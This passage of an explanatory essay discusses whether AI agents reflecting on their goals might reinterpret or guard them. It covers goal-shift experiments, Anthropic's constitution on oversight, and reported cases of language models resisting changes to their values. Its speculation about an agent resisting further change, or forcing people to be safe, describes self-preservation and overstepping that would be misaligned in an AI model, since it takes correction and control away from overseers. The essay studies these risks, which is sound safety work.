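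One result suggests that some reasoning about a goal can help an agent follow it. The researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version that reasons before answering usually adopted it. But the researchers warn that agents holding firmly to a goal could be harder to correct, as Everitt and colleagues found for the realistic agent.

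### Reasoning upwards from a task

These experiments gave models no reason to examine where their goals came from, but a long enough task might. For example, a model replanting a slope for villagers has to recall, after each step, what that step was for. Once it has traced the purpose back to the villagers' request, it could report that the job is done or examine why it does what they ask.

An agent has a practical reason to ask what its work is for, because if it misunderstands the purpose, it may do the wrong work. But nobody has written down the answer for a language model. Its most general goals exist only as habits that training left in its weights, and those habits may fit several interpretations. The agent might conclude that being helpful means following any instructions in its conversation, whoever wrote them, or that preventing harm requires forcing people to be safe. It could reach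 such conclusions by imagining situations far from its training, such as being in charge of an entire valley. Even if it had behaved well in every familiar situation, its habits might then lead it to conclusions its makers had never checked.

There are good reasons to expect less trouble than this. Training on people's requests may teach a model to stop when it reaches the request, and a model that looks further may decide that its goals need no revision. A conclusion reached in one conversation also disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system has memory. And kind people who think about their values usually remain kind, though it is unclear how far this applies to language models, which lack the brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working in people whatever they conclude. Lucassen and his colleagues' tests of stepping back did not cover what models conclude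 about their most general goals.

An agent might even begin this kind of reflection in order to protect its goals. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to make its goals clear before it protected them. Similarly, a model whose goals compete for its time has a reason to check how it ranks them before it fixes the ranking. It might then resist any further change. Whether this is good for the people who rely on it depends on what it concluded while it was still open to change.

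### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer judgment to strict rules in most situations. By good values they mean real care for others and the practical wisdom to act on it, rather than a fixed set of correct values. They explain their reasons throughout because they want Claude to understand and, ideally, agree with them. They also expect to revise the document and think that parts of it may look deeply wrong in retrospect.

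Some commitments are much firmer. Askell and colleagues ask Claude, in the current period, to give the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. This commitment is meant to hold despite flaws in Claude's values, despite people's attempts to argue Claude out of it, and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Askell and colleagues explain that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

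On this approach Claude can examine its values, but some of its conduct does not depend on what it concludes. This avoids one problem with forbidding questions, which is that Claude would have to recognise a dangerous thought in order to avoid it. In the forest, this would be like letting the agent think whatever it liked about w while the villagers kept the power to stop the drones. But the commitment to oversight is one of Claude's own dispositions, and reflection might weaken it like any other. Askell and colleagues seem to rely on two defences. They give Claude an argument for the commitment that it might accept on reflection, that a good person in its position would also accept a check on their judgment. They also ask Claude to keep the commitment even if it comes to reject that argument. Whether training can make a model keep the commitment in that case is an empirical question.

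Anthropic also does not expect Claude to finish reflecting before it acts. In a passage of Claude's constitution that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving hard philosophical questions. A separate summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes the constitution as basing Claude's psychological stability on its values rather than on certainty about metaphysics. So Claude could remain unsure what kind of thing it is without seeing this as a threat to its values.

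According to the same summary, Anthropic showed the full text to four Claude models and asked them 25 times whether they endorsed it. Even unanimous agreement would be weak evidence that the values were right, because Anthropic trains Claude on the document.

### The question that remains untested

No experiment has tested whether a language model forgoes useful reflection to protect its goals. There is some evidence that models protect their goals from changes made by people. As Arike and colleagues note, Greenblatt and others reported in 2024 that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt tells them to. But those changes come from developers, as in the goal-guarding story. A model that resists retraining might be quite willing to examine its goals by itself, and might even want to do so first.

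A direct test would need a task in which a model serves its current goals better if it first works out what they are. The model would also have to believe that working this out could change them, and that the change would last, which probably requires memory or further training. Experimenters could then vary the chance that reflection corrupts the model's goal. In the earlier example, an agent that was 60% sure of its goal benefited from reflecting as long as that chance was below 35%. A model that refused to reflect at 5% would be guarding its goal more closely than that calculation justifies, while one that reflected at 80% would be reckless or would not care whether its goal survived.

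A model's refusal to review its goals would be hard to interpret, because it might refuse just to save effort. Experimenters could also offer it an equally long review of its methods, which would not threaten its goals, and see whether it refused less often. Without such a comparison, a model that stops after one round, as Claude Opus often did, might be protecting its values or might have found nothing to fix, and its own explanation would be the only evidence.
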